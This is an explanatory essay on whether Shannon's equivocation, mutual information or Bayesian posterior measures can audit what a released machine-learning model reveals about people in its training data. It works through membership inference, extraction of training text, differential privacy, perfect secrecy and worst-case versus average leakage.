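# Can Shannon's equivocation or Bayesian posterior risk be used to audit what a released model reveals about the people in its training data?

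## What can a released model reveal about a person, and what must an audit measure?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Developers adjust the weights until the program predicts its training data well. A language model is trained on text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Much of that text concerns identifiable people, because it comes from web pages, emails or clinical notes. After training, the developer may release the model by letting outsiders download the weights or send queries through an interface, but usually does not release the training data.

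A privacy audit tries to measure how much an outsider could learn from a released model about the people in its training data. Two candidate measures are equivocation and posterior risk. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined equivocation in the 1940s as the average uncertainty about a secret that remains after someone sees something related to it. Posterior risk is a family of Bayesian measures of either one observer's final belief about one person or how much that belief changed. Whether either is suitable for an audit depends on what a model can reveal and what an auditor can compute.

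Releasing a model is different from releasing its training data. As *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out, someone who has only the model must carry out an attack to infer anything about the records. Attacks have different targets, and the term "leakage" is often used for four outcomes that an audit must distinguish.

### Membership, exact text, missing attributes and general facts

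The least an attacker can learn is membership, the fact that a particular record was in the training data. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, describes the case that made this kind of disclosure notorious. A genome study had published how common each genetic variant was among its participants. Other researchers combined those frequencies with the frequencies in the general population and one person's DNA, and could tell whether that person had taken part. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, then changed their rules on access to such statistics. The same reasoning applies to models as to these averages. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, by Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), notes that presence in a clinical model's training set could reveal a person's disease. *SoK*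 (2022), a survey of privacy attacks on machine learning, also allows the target to be a "subject", someone who may have contributed several records.

An outsider may also recover a record's exact text. Brown and colleagues cite an attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that extracted a real person's full name, address and phone number. The usual test, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and compares its continuation with the other 50. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that two commercial systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word when asked to continue it from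 its opening words. Unlike a private record, a bestseller circulates in many copies, so the result is evidence of how much text a model can hold, not of how exposed a person mentioned once would be.

An outsider who has part of a person's record can use the model to infer a missing attribute. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tests this on EHRMamba2, a model that generates hospital records as sequences of medical codes. The researchers took patients from the training data, removed every code directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, and sampled many continuations of what was left. When the prompt held only demographic details such as age and sex, the predictions were close to chance. Longer prompts gave more accurate predictions. One described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was soon discharged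 from the emergency department, and the model produced alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations. About 7% of the patients had a substance-abuse diagnosis. The researchers saw no relevant cue in the prompt and flagged the case for further testing. They were right to do so, but falls are weak evidence of heavy drinking, and a good doctor might have suspected it without having seen this patient's file.

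The last outcome is a general fact that also applies to the person. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues give the standard example in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017). An observer knows that Alice smokes, reads a study that links smoking to lung disease, and concludes that Alice is at high risk. The conclusion may be unwelcome, and Kasiviswanathan and Smith, in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008), imagine an insurer raising premiums because of it. But the observer would have reached the same conclusion whether or not Alice took part in the study. The survey by Dwork and colleagues classes this case as "the attack that isn't".

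The output alone does not show whether a model has leaked a person's attribute or stated a general fact. "This patient probably has HIV" could be either. In one of the hospital cases, the prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV; Tonekaboni and colleagues treated that as sound medical inference. They want a model to infer tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not in a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's training record contained the disease. The test is whether a model trained without this record would support the same guess. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) base their whole account on this counterfactual in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*. They count an unwanted inference as a breach only if the inclusion of the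 person's own data caused it. Memorisation is defined similarly, as the information a model holds about a particular training text beyond what it could have learned from the population that the text came from.

An auditor also cannot assume that a measurement of one outcome predicts the others. In tests on fine-tuned language models (models trained further on a smaller, specialised data set), *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that membership scores did not reliably predict which individual examples an attacker could extract.

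### How an observer's belief changes

Some notation makes these outcomes comparable. Call the secret X. For membership, X is a single bit, 1 if the record was in the training data and 0 if it was not. For text and attributes, X is the content of the record or the missing part of it. Call Y whatever the observer sees, which may be the weights themselves or a score computed from the model's answers. The observer could be a stranger, an insurer or a former spouse, and starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for X before seeing Y. The probabilities afterwards are the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two, and for a yes-or-no secret it is simplest in terms of odds:

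P(X=1 | Y) / P(X=0 | Y) = [P(X=1) / P(X=0)] × [P(Y | X=1) / P(Y | X=0)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the record was in the data, divided by the probability of the observation if the record was not.

How much a membership test reveals depends heavily on the prior. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports a test that flags 14.0% of the records that were in the training data and only 0.1% of those that were not. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 14.0 / 0.1 = 140. If a stranger thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that a certain email was in the data, a flag changes the odds from 1:999 to 140:999, which raises the probability to about 12%. A former colleague who already thought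 it 50% likely ends at 99.3% on the same evidence. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence. It occurs for 86% of members and 99.9% of non-members, a ratio of 0.86, so the colleague's estimate drops only from 50% to 46%.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith state the rule more generally, with a prior over entire data sets. The likelihood is then the probability that the procedure, run on a given dataset, would have produced the output the observer saw. The ratio is hard to obtain for a trained model because it compares the models that training could have produced with and without the record, and an auditor outside the company has only one model.

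### Differential privacy

One way round the difficulty is to limit the likelihood ratio in advance. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced the idea, now called differential privacy, in 2006. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as a training run with added noise, and let D and D′ be any two data sets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

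P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The inequality must hold with D and D′ in either order. All the randomness is in M, and the definition makes no assumption about where the data came from or what the observer knows. In the original version, δ is zero.

Kifer and colleagues consider an attacker who knows everything about everyone else in the data and wants to guess one fact about one person. When δ is zero, that person's participation can multiply the odds of a correct guess by at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 7.4 at ε = 2. At ε = 2, the stranger with one chance in a thousand could reach 0.7% at most, and the colleague at even odds could reach 88%. So an ε of 2 protects well against a stranger but rather poorly against someone who already has a good chance of guessing correctly.

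δ is an allowance added on top, and people often misread it. Kifer and colleagues warn that it is not the probability that the odds move by more than e^ε. It does limit the probability of an output that could never have occurred without the record, in other words of certain exposure. To see why it must be tiny, take a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's record in full. It satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. The usual advice is therefore to keep δ far below 1/n.

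At least one released language model has been trained with such a guarantee from the start. In *VaultGemma* (2025), Google researchers describe a one-billion-parameter model of that name, with ε at most 2.0 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. A membership test with 0.1% false alarms could then catch at most about 0.74% of members, compared with the 14.0% that Ilić and colleagues reached on models without this protection. The researchers also ran the 50-token extraction test on roughly a million training samples and found memorised text in every earlier Gemma model but none in VaultGemma. The protection made the model less useful, and they rated it about equal to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

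The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person, and repeated sequences count separately. The training set of 13 trillion tokens makes some 13 billion such sequences, so δ is roughly 1/n rather than far below it. That would be alarming in a procedure that published records at random. It is less alarming for VaultGemma, whose training adds Gaussian noise, because Kifer and colleagues show that the basic Gaussian procedure never produces an output that exposes a record with certainty.

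A more basic limit is that ε describes the training procedure, across all the models it might have produced. A single file of weights has no ε of its own, so an outsider who holds only the file cannot determine the procedure's ε from it.

### Six tests for an audit measure

*Technical Privacy Metrics* (Wagner and Eckhoff, 2015) describes more than eighty privacy measures and finds no general consensus on the conditions such a measure should meet. Six conditions are hard to do without when auditing a released model.

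1. The measure has a value for an individual. People want to know about their own exposure, and a low average over millions of records leaves room for a few who are fully exposed.

2. An auditor can compute it from one released model. Standard audits retrain the model many times, or randomise which records enter a single training run, and in practice only the developer can do either. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, describe the result as an "accountability gap", in which the riskiest systems are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

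3. The auditor knows which way it errs. An attack that fails may simply be a weak attack, and Brown and colleagues argue that current results understate the risk because attacks keep improving. The error can also run the other way. Cebere and colleagues imagine an audit that uses books from before 2020 as known members and books from after 2023 as known non-members. Vocabulary alone would separate the two groups, and the audit would report a leak even if the model held no information about any of the books. A figure that may be too high or too low, by an unknown amount, bounds nothing.

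4. It separates memorisation from knowledge of the population. Without this, an accurate medical model looks like a breach of every patient's privacy, including patients who were never in the data.

5. It adds up over several releases. Suppose two hospitals with overlapping patients each publish results under a limit of ε. Dwork and colleagues prove that the combined limit for a patient of both is 2ε. Many older techniques have no such rule. One is k-anonymity, which makes each published record match at least k − 1 others; Kifer and colleagues note that releases which each pass a test of that sort can, taken together, reveal individual records completely. Developers who publish a new version of a model every few months, trained on much the same data, face the same arithmetic.

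6. A non-specialist can read it. Among the proposals that Wagner and Eckhoff collect is one that "mathematically inclined laypeople" should understand the measure. A factor on the odds of a correct guess probably passes; δ does not. Misreadings have practical consequences: when the US standards agency NIST issued guidelines in 2025 for judging claims of differential privacy, its example was a software vendor who promises that nobody could ever be re-identified.

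## What did Shannon mean by equivocation and perfect secrecy?

Shannon developed equivocation and perfect secrecy for messages that one party sends to another. His founding paper on information theory, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), introduced equivocation to measure how much of a message noise destroys in transmission. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) applied the same quantity to ciphers, where the sender wants an eavesdropper to be as uncertain as possible.

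### Entropy, equivocation and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a quantity X before learning its value. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, a choice among eight equally likely values has 3 bits, and a certain outcome has none. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits. Shannon proved that his formula is the only one, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three simple requirements, one of which is that uncertainty should grow with the number of equally likely options. He attached little weight to the proof and wrote that the real justification of the definition would lie in its consequences.

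The posterior that an observer holds after seeing Y has an entropy too. For one particular observation y, this is H(X|Y=y). Equivocation is the average of these entropies over everything the observer might have seen, weighted by how often each observation occurs:

H(X|Y) = Σ P(y) H(X|Y=y)

Textbooks now call Shannon's equivocation conditional entropy, H(X|Y). Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is how much seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. It is never negative and is zero only if X and Y are independent.

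Shannon explained the need for the definition with a line that carries 1,000 random binary digits a second, of which noise flips one in a hundred. The equivocation is 0.081 bits per digit, so the line delivers 919 bits of information a second. Counting the digits that arrive correctly would give 990 a second. But the same count would give 500 on a line so noisy that its output had nothing to do with its input, because half the digits would still match by chance, even though the line delivered no information. Counting an attacker's correct guesses in a privacy attack has the same problem, because some of them would have been correct without the model.

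If noise flips one digit in ten, someone who receives a 1 is 90% sure that the sender sent a 1, and the same holds for a 0. The posterior has an entropy of 0.469 bits in both cases, so the equivocation is 0.469 bits and the mutual information is 0.531 bits. The receiver's best guess is now right 90% of the time instead of 50%, even though nearly half of the original uncertainty remains.

Equivocation has a practical meaning in the long run. Shannon proved that a helper who sees both ends of the line needs to send the receiver about as many bits as the equivocation, here 469 for every 1,000 digits, to correct nearly all the errors. Someone who downloads a model's weights, however, has received only one output. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that this kind of average suits a channel in constant use, but not an adversary who receives a single output or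 a handful.

### The cipher model and perfect secrecy

In Shannon's model of a cipher, a message M comes from a source with known probabilities. The sender picks a key K at random, independently of the message, and uses it to turn M into a cryptogram E. The receiver already has the same key and uses it to reverse the transformation. An enemy intercepts E and knows every transformation the sender might have used and the probability of each, but doesn't have the key. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) describes how the enemy can average over the possible keys to get the probability of each message given the cryptogram. Shannon defended the assumption that the enemy knows this much as pessimistic and therefore safe. He also thought it realistic, since enemies eventually find out which system is in use.

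All the secrecy in this model comes from the enemy not knowing which of several possible keys the sender used. If only one key is possible, the enemy can reverse the transformation and know as much as the receiver.

A cipher has perfect secrecy if

P(M|E) = P(M) for every message M and every cryptogram E

and if this remains true whatever the prior probabilities of the messages. By Bayes' rule, it amounts to requiring that every message be equally likely to produce a given cryptogram. Every likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, so a stranger and a well-informed colleague both keep the beliefs they started with. Shannon anticipated a purist's objection, that the enemy has at least learned that someone sent a message. His remedy was to include a blank among the possible messages and to encipher that too.

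The smallest perfect cipher hides a single yes or no. Key A turns "yes" into 0 and "no" into 1, key B does the reverse, and the sender tosses a fair coin to choose between them. An enemy who intercepts a 0 knows the message was either "yes" under key A or "no" under key B. The two keys are equally likely, so the 0 is no evidence for either answer, and an enemy who thought "yes" was 90% likely beforehand still thinks so. This is a one-bit version of the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a new random piece of key for each piece of the message.

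The noisy line with one error in ten is equivalent to the same cipher with one key used more often than the other. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely, but the sender uses key B only 10% of the time. A 0 now means "yes" with probability 0.9. The key's entropy and the enemy's equivocation about the message are both 0.469 bits.

That agreement illustrates a general limit. Anyone who has both the cryptogram and the key can work out the message, so an enemy who has the cryptogram cannot be more uncertain about the message than about the key:

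H(M|E) ≤ H(K|E) ≤ H(K)

Perfect secrecy requires H(M|E) = H(M), and therefore H(K) ≥ H(M), which means the key must contain at least as much uncertainty as the message. Shannon also gave a counting argument that needs no prior. Under any one key, different messages must give different cryptograms, or the receiver could not tell them apart, so there are at least as many cryptograms as messages. Under perfect secrecy, each message must also be able to produce every cryptogram the enemy might see. For a given message, each cryptogram requires a different key, so there must be at least as many keys as messages. Because perfect systems need so much key, Shannon recommended them only for correspondence of the highest importance or for cases with very few possible messages.

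The one-bit cipher also shows two difficulties for an auditor. Equivocation has to be compared with H(M) to tell how much the enemy learned, and H(M) depends on a prior. For example, an equivocation of 0.469 bits can come from a fair message under a biased key, where the enemy learns a lot, or from a message that was 90% likely to be "yes" from the start under a fair key, where the enemy learns nothing.

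The other difficulty concerns repeated releases. The cryptogram alone is independent of the message, and so is the key, but anyone who has both can recover the message. Two releases can therefore each have zero mutual information with a secret and together reveal all of it. This means that, without further conditions, mutual information does not meet the requirement that a measure add up over several releases.

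### How uncertainty falls with more text

Shannon treated equivocation as a function of N, the number of letters the enemy has intercepted. He worked through an example by hand with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet. He picked a starting point at random in a book and landed inside the word "increases", so the message began "creas". With 26 possible shifts, the uncertainty about the key started at 4.7 bits. Using tables of how often letters and letter combinations occur in English, he calculated the probability of each shift after each intercepted letter. Converted from his decimal units, the uncertainty fell to 4.1 bits after one letter, then to 3.2, 2.0 and 0.9, and to zero after five.

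After four letters, only two readings were left, the correct one, "crea", with a probability of 37%, and "pern", with 63%. Entropy had fallen by about four-fifths even though the enemy favoured the wrong answer, because entropy measures how concentrated someone's beliefs are, whether or not they are true.

For more complicated ciphers, Shannon approximated. English is redundant, meaning that the letters already seen limit the choice of the next one, and this lets the enemy rule out keys that would turn the cryptogram into nonsense. If D is the redundancy in bits per letter, each intercepted letter removes about D bits of uncertainty about the key:

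H(K|E) ≈ H(K) − D × N

The uncertainty nearly disappears when N reaches about H(K)/D, which Shannon called the unicity distance. Beyond that length, a cryptogram normally has only one sensible solution. For a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, he put the distance at about 27 letters. This matched practical experience, in which cryptograms of 30 letters nearly always had a single solution and those of 20 letters usually had several. The enemy's success depends on knowing English as much as on having the cryptogram, because in a language without redundancy every decipherment would look equally plausible, however much text was intercepted.

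Equivocation does not measure the work needed to find the answer, because it assumes an enemy with unlimited time. A letter-substitution cipher has no uncertainty left after 30 letters, but Shannon estimated that a machine testing a million keys a second would need trillions of years to try them all. People nevertheless solve such ciphers with pencil and paper by counting letter frequencies. Shannon warned designers that resisting every known method was not enough, since many ciphers had done so and then been broken by new ones. Later cryptographers included the enemy's limits in the definition of secrecy. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) traces a line from perfect secrecy to semantic security, a 1984 notion that requires secrecy only against an enemy with realistic computing power. An auditor who estimates a model's equivocation from a failed attack will tend to put it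 too high, because a stronger attack might succeed.

### An average over observations

Perfect secrecy means that no possible cryptogram changes the enemy's beliefs about the message, whereas equivocation is the enemy's remaining uncertainty about the message, averaged over all cryptograms. If the equivocation equals the full entropy of the message, the system has perfect secrecy. When the equivocation is lower, it doesn't determine how much a particular cryptogram reveals.

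Shannon knew this. The figures in his Caesar example are for one cryptogram, and he noted that the proper average over all cryptograms was too laborious to compute. Near the end of his treatment, he suggested describing a cipher by the whole distribution of uncertainty across cryptograms. He wrote that if the messages come from a mixture of sources with different statistics, the mean can fall between the groups and describe the system poorly. The same weakness later became the main objection to average measures of privacy.

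*Does Additional Information Always Reduce Anonymity?* (Diaz, Troncoso and Danezis, 2007) gives an example in which a particular observation leaves the observer more uncertain than before. Alice sends email through a mix, a relay that holds messages back and forwards them in random order to prevent observers from matching senders to recipients. An attacker knows from Alice's habits how likely a message is to be for each of five people: 4% for B, 6% for C, 10% for D, 30% for E and 50% for F. The entropy of this distribution is 1.78 bits. After Alice sends a message, the attacker watches the relay and sees deliveries to B, C, D, E and F, in that order. The relay forwards her message in the first round with probability 1/2, in the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so B is the most likely recipient judging by timing alone.

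Bayes' rule multiplies the two pieces of evidence. For B the product is 0.04 × 1/2, for F it is 0.5 × 1/32, and after rescaling all five people have probabilities between 15% and 25%. The entropy has risen to 2.3 bits, close to the maximum for five people. An earlier paper had argued that extra information always lowers the attacker's uncertainty. Diaz and colleagues explained that it had confused the equivocation, which extra information cannot raise, with the entropy of the posterior after one observation, which can rise.

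The observation increased the entropy, which measures the attacker's overall uncertainty, but it did not improve everyone's privacy. The probability of F fell from 50% to 19%, while the probability of B rose from 4% to about 25%. If the secret is that Alice writes to B, the attacker now considers it about six times as likely as before.

### From ciphers to personal data

Researchers in data mining began using these quantities for personal records around 2001. In *On the Design and Quantification of Privacy Preserving Data Mining Algorithms*, Agrawal and Aggarwal considered people who add random noise to a number, such as their income, before sharing it. An analyst who knows the distribution of the noise can reconstruct the distribution of true values across the population without knowing any individual's value. An earlier measure had equated privacy with the width of the range in which the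 true value could lie, given the noisy one. Agrawal and Aggarwal objected that the analyst can use the reconstructed distribution to narrow that range.

They replaced it with a measure based on differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous quantities:

h(X) = −∫ f(x) log₂ f(x) dx

Here f is the probability density of X. They defined the privacy of X as 2^h(X). For a value spread evenly over an interval, this is the length of the interval. A value with a privacy of 2 is thus as uncertain as one that could lie anywhere in an interval of length 2. If Z is the noisy value that the analyst receives, the fraction of privacy lost is

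1 − 2^(−I(X;Z))

In their example, X is equally likely to lie between 0 and 1 or between 4 and 5, and is evenly spread within each range. Its privacy is 2. The noise is evenly spread between −1 and 1, and the old measure still gives a privacy of 2 after the release. But a noisy value below 2 can only have come from the lower range, and one above 3 only from the upper. The mutual information is 1.25 bits, so the privacy loss is 1 − 2^(−1.25), or 58%, and the remaining privacy is 0.84.

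The new figure is an improvement, but it can still mislead. One of the 1.25 bits tells the analyst whether X is in the low or the high range, and the analyst always learns this. If low values belonged to healthy patients and high values to sick ones, the release would reveal everyone's diagnosis at a reported loss of 58%. The scale also understates the loss for yes-or-no secrets, such as whether someone is in the training data. A fair bit that becomes fully known has a mutual information of 1 bit with the release, so the formula gives a loss of only 50%. For the bit with one error in ten, it gives 31%.

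*Differential entropy and privacy* also notes that 2^h(X) depends on the unit of measurement, so a person's height has more "privacy" in centimetres than in inches. The fractional loss avoids this defect because changing the unit multiplies the privacy before and after the release by the same factor.

Sankar, Rajagopalan and Poor (2010), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Privacy*, applied equivocation to databases. They divide a table's columns into public and private ones (a column may be both) and suppose that the owner publishes an altered version of the table. They measure privacy as the average number of bits of uncertainty per row that a user still has about the private columns, given the published table and anything else the user knows. They define usefulness as a limit on how far the published values may differ from the true ones. They prove that an owner who publishes as little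 information as that limit allows also gets the most privacy possible. A designer can use this result to calculate exactly how much privacy is possible at each level of usefulness. The result assumes that the rows are independent draws from a probability distribution known to everyone involved. This is a reasonable idealisation for a table of medical measurements but much harder to defend for web text.

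Entropy does not measure how close the possible values are to each other. Alfalayleh and Brankovic (2014), in *Quantifying Privacy*, illustrate this with a salary database that answers questions about groups. There are two women on the academic staff, and the database gives their highest salary as 107,000 and their average as 78,500. Layla, one of the two, must earn either 107,000 or 50,000. Two other academics are 37 years old, with a highest salary of 80,000 and the same average, so one of them, Qays, earns either 80,000 or 77,000. An intruder has exactly 1 bit of uncertainty in each case, but knows Qays's salary to within 3,000.

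Their alternative, Confidential Attribute Equivocation, treats values as the same if they lie within some distance of each other, and tracks how the entropy falls as that distance grows. Layla's bit of entropy remains until the distance reaches 57,000, and Qays's only until it reaches 3,000. Despite its name, the measure is calculated from one intruder's beliefs after particular answers, so it is closer to the entropy of a single posterior than to Shannon's average. Its value also depends on what the intruder already knows. The other woman on the staff knows her own salary, so she can work out Layla's exactly from the average salary.

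### Training as a cipher

A released model can be compared to a cryptogram, with the training data as the message, training as the enciphering, and the weights as the enciphered text. Asking whether a record was in the data resembles asking whether the sender enciphered a real message or Shannon's blank. Shannon's definitions carry over unchanged. If X is a record and Y the weights, H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about the record that remains for someone who has the weights. His theorems don't carry over in the same way, because they rely on features of a cipher that training lacks.

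Unlike a cipher, model training has no key. Developers use random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the data, but nobody can use those numbers to turn the finished weights back into the text. Training also discards most of the detail in the data, since the weights are usually much smaller than the text. The rule that equivocation cannot exceed the entropy of the key therefore fails. Even a training run with no randomness can leave enormous uncertainty about the data set as a whole, but that uncertainty is not evidence that any particular record is safe.

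When a model is released, the closest equivalent to a key protecting one person's data is everyone else's data. For example, if a procedure publishes only whether the number of people who answered "yes" to a question is odd or even, the other answers can hide Alice's answer as a one-time pad would. The result reveals nothing about her answer to an observer who regards the others as independent fair coin tosses, but an observer who knows all the others can work hers out immediately. Senders can guard a key and destroy it after use, whereas a developer can't control other people's records, which may be on the open web or in a competitor's training set. Any equivocation reported for Alice therefore depends on an assumption about how much of that data the observer already knows.

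A cipher also has a legitimate receiver, who holds a key that the enemy lacks. All users of a released model get the same weights or the same interface. Sankar and colleagues write that every user of a database is potentially an adversary, and that the designer cannot use a secret key or a better channel to favour the honest ones. With a released model, an answer that is useful to a doctor may also expose a patient.

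A useful model therefore cannot achieve perfect secrecy. Weights independent of the training data would satisfy it, but the model would have learned nothing. Sankar and colleagues make the same point about a database owner who publishes nothing. Requiring perfect secrecy for one record at a time, against an observer who may know all the others, doesn't help. If changing a single record never altered the probability of any output, then replacing every record in turn wouldn't alter it either, so the output would not depend on the data at all.

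A useful model must therefore allow some likelihood ratios to differ from 1. Like Shannon's perfect secrecy, differential privacy with δ = 0 constrains every possible observation, but it lets the ratio rise as far as e^ε. A bound on equivocation limits only the average leakage, so a rare observation can still expose a person completely.

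## Why can a reassuring average hide the full exposure of a few people?

Suppose 1,000 people each have a secret 20-bit number, with all 1,048,576 possible values equally likely. Mechanism A publishes each person's full number with probability 0.01 and otherwise publishes nothing about that person. Mechanism B publishes only the first bit of each number, and that bit is wrong with probability 0.243.

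Under A, an observer has 20 bits of uncertainty about 99% of people and none about the other 1%, so the equivocation is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 bits per person. Under B, 19 bits of each person's number stay hidden and the remaining, noisy bit keeps 0.8 bits of uncertainty, so the equivocation is also 19.8 bits. An auditor who reported only the equivocation would rate the two as equally safe. Yet A fully reveals the numbers of about ten people, while B changes the odds of any statement about a person's number by a factor of at most 0.757/0.243, or about 3.1.

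### Rare breaches in randomised data

Data mining researchers noticed this problem soon after Agrawal and Aggarwal proposed their entropy-based measure of privacy loss. Evfimievski's *Randomization in Privacy Preserving Data Mining* revisits Agrawal and Aggarwal's example, in which a value lies between 0 and 1 or between 4 and 5, and the noise lies between −1 and 1. Suppose someone wants to hide that their value is at most 0.01, which an analyst initially thinks is 0.5% likely. A noisy value below −0.99 is possible only if the true value is below 0.01, so an analyst who sees one knows the secret for certain. This happens to about one record in 80,000, which is too few to change the mutual information much.

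His other example shows that randomisation can fail even when it looks heavy. A shop wants to know which products people buy together. Its customers each buy 10 items from a range of 10,000. To protect their privacy, software replaces each item with a random one 80% of the time before the shop sees the basket. Out of ten million baskets, 1% contain a certain set of three items, and another 5% contain exactly two of the three. All three items survive in only 0.8% of the baskets that had them, which is 800 baskets. But chance replacements complete the set in only about 14 others. When the shop sees the set in a basket, the probability that the customer really bought all three therefore rises from 1% to 98%.

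Evfimievski, Gehrke and Srikant (2003) objected that an analyst could learn things about some records with high confidence even though privacy was preserved on average. They proposed limiting the change in belief instead. Choose two probabilities, a low one ρ₁ and a higher one ρ₂. A randomisation method allows a ρ₁-to-ρ₂ breach if there is some property Q of a person's data and some possible output y for which

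P(Q) ≤ ρ₁ and P(Q | y) ≥ ρ₂

The basket example is a 1%-to-98% breach. Checking this definition directly would require going through every sensitive property and knowing how common each one is. Evfimievski had pointed out about an earlier version that someone has to decide which properties count as sensitive, and that a long list may require so much noise that the data become useless.

Amplification avoids this by looking only at the randomisation method. A method amplifies by at most γ if, for every output y and every pair of possible inputs x₁ and x₂,

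P(y | x₁) ≤ γ × P(y | x₂)

By Bayes' rule, no output can then multiply the odds of any property by more than γ. A ρ₁-to-ρ₂ breach is therefore impossible whenever

ρ₂(1 − ρ₁) / [ρ₁(1 − ρ₂)] > γ

Raising a belief from 5% to 50%, for instance, multiplies its odds by 19, from 1:19 to even. Mechanism B has a γ of about 3.1, so it can raise a 5% belief to 14% at most. Mechanism A has no finite γ, because it can publish the number 7 for Alice only if her number is 7. The guarantee holds whatever the distribution of the original data. Boreale and Paolini (2012), in *Worst- and Average-Case Privacy Breaches in Randomization Mechanisms*, later showed that such a limit is also necessary. If no observer, whatever their prior, may see the probability of any property change by more than a given factor, then the likelihood ratios must stay within that factor.

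### The lottery

Dwork and colleagues credit the objection to Evfimievski's group and describe differential privacy as the same definition adapted to a wider class of procedures, including those that answer a series of queries. Their own counterexample, which resembles mechanism A, is a procedure that publishes each record in a database independently with a small probability p. Adding or removing one person changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most p, so the procedure looks safe by this additive measure.

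Making p smaller does not fix the additive measure. If changing one of n records could shift any probability by only much less than 1/n, even replacing all of them would change little, and the output would be useless as a statistic. A useful procedure therefore needs an allowance of roughly 1/n or more, but with p = 1/n, the publishing procedure still exposes one person per run on average. A limit on the ratio of probabilities allows useful statistics and forbids this procedure, because Alice's record appears with probability p if she is in the database and probability zero if she isn't. Dwork and colleagues call sacrificing a few people each time a "lottery" philosophy and find it unpalatable.

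Their word choice is fair, because the rejection is an ethical judgement. Each person in mechanism A faces only a 1% risk, and people accept risks of that size elsewhere. *Worst-Case Privacy* (Liu, 2025), an economics paper, makes the judgement explicit as an axiom. If a retailer may not collect some trait from all its customers, it may not collect it from a random 1% of them either. This axiom and the requirement that a more informative release never counts as more private together force the measure to score each possible observation and report the highest score. Economic models of the cost of information usually make the opposite assumption, under which any release becomes acceptable if it happens rarely enough. Someone who applies that assumption to privacy has no reason to accept Liu's conclusion.

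The choice of measure also changes what an auditor has to prove. Liu notes that under a worst-case measure, one confirmed inference of a private attribute is conclusive. Under mutual information, the auditor would also have to show that such inferences happen often enough to matter.

### What equivocation guarantees

The problem also appears in computer security, where researchers measure how much a program's output reveals about a secret input. Geoffrey Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) compares two programs that each take a 64-bit secret, with all values equally likely. The first prints the entire secret if its last three bits are all zero and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints only the last nine bits.

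The program that sometimes prints everything leaks 8.17 bits of mutual information and the nine-bit program leaks 9, so the nine-bit program is slightly worse by Shannon's measure. But the program that sometimes prints everything lets an adversary name the secret at least one time in eight. The nine-bit program leaves 55 bits unknown, so a guess succeeds about once in 36 quadrillion attempts.

Equivocation does put a limit on correct guesses, through Fano's inequality. Let P_e be the probability that the observer's best single guess is wrong, averaged over everything the observer might see, and let N be the number of possible secrets. Then

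H(X|Y) ≤ h(P_e) + P_e × log₂(N − 1)

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The second covers the uncertainty about the true value when the guess is wrong. Since h is never more than 1, a simpler version follows, which is the one Smith uses:

P_e ≥ [H(X|Y) − 1] / log₂(N − 1)

With 19.8 bits of equivocation about a 20-bit secret, the simpler version of Fano's inequality shows that guesses fail at least 94% of the time. The full version raises this to 98.4%, so guesses succeed at most 1.6% of the time. Mechanism A reaches 1%, which leaves little room to improve the bound. Under mechanism B, the success rate is only about one in 693,000. The inequality holds for both, but an auditor who knows only the equivocation cannot rule out a mechanism like A.

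A similar calculation limits the number of people who are fully exposed. The uncertainty about any one person is at most 20 bits, so if the average is 19.8, at most 1% of people can have none. Mechanism A exposes exactly that many. The guarantee weakens quickly as the population grows. To ensure that the expected number of fully exposed people is below one in a population of ten million, the equivocation would have to be within 0.000002 bits of its maximum, and nobody can estimate the entropy of personal text that precisely.

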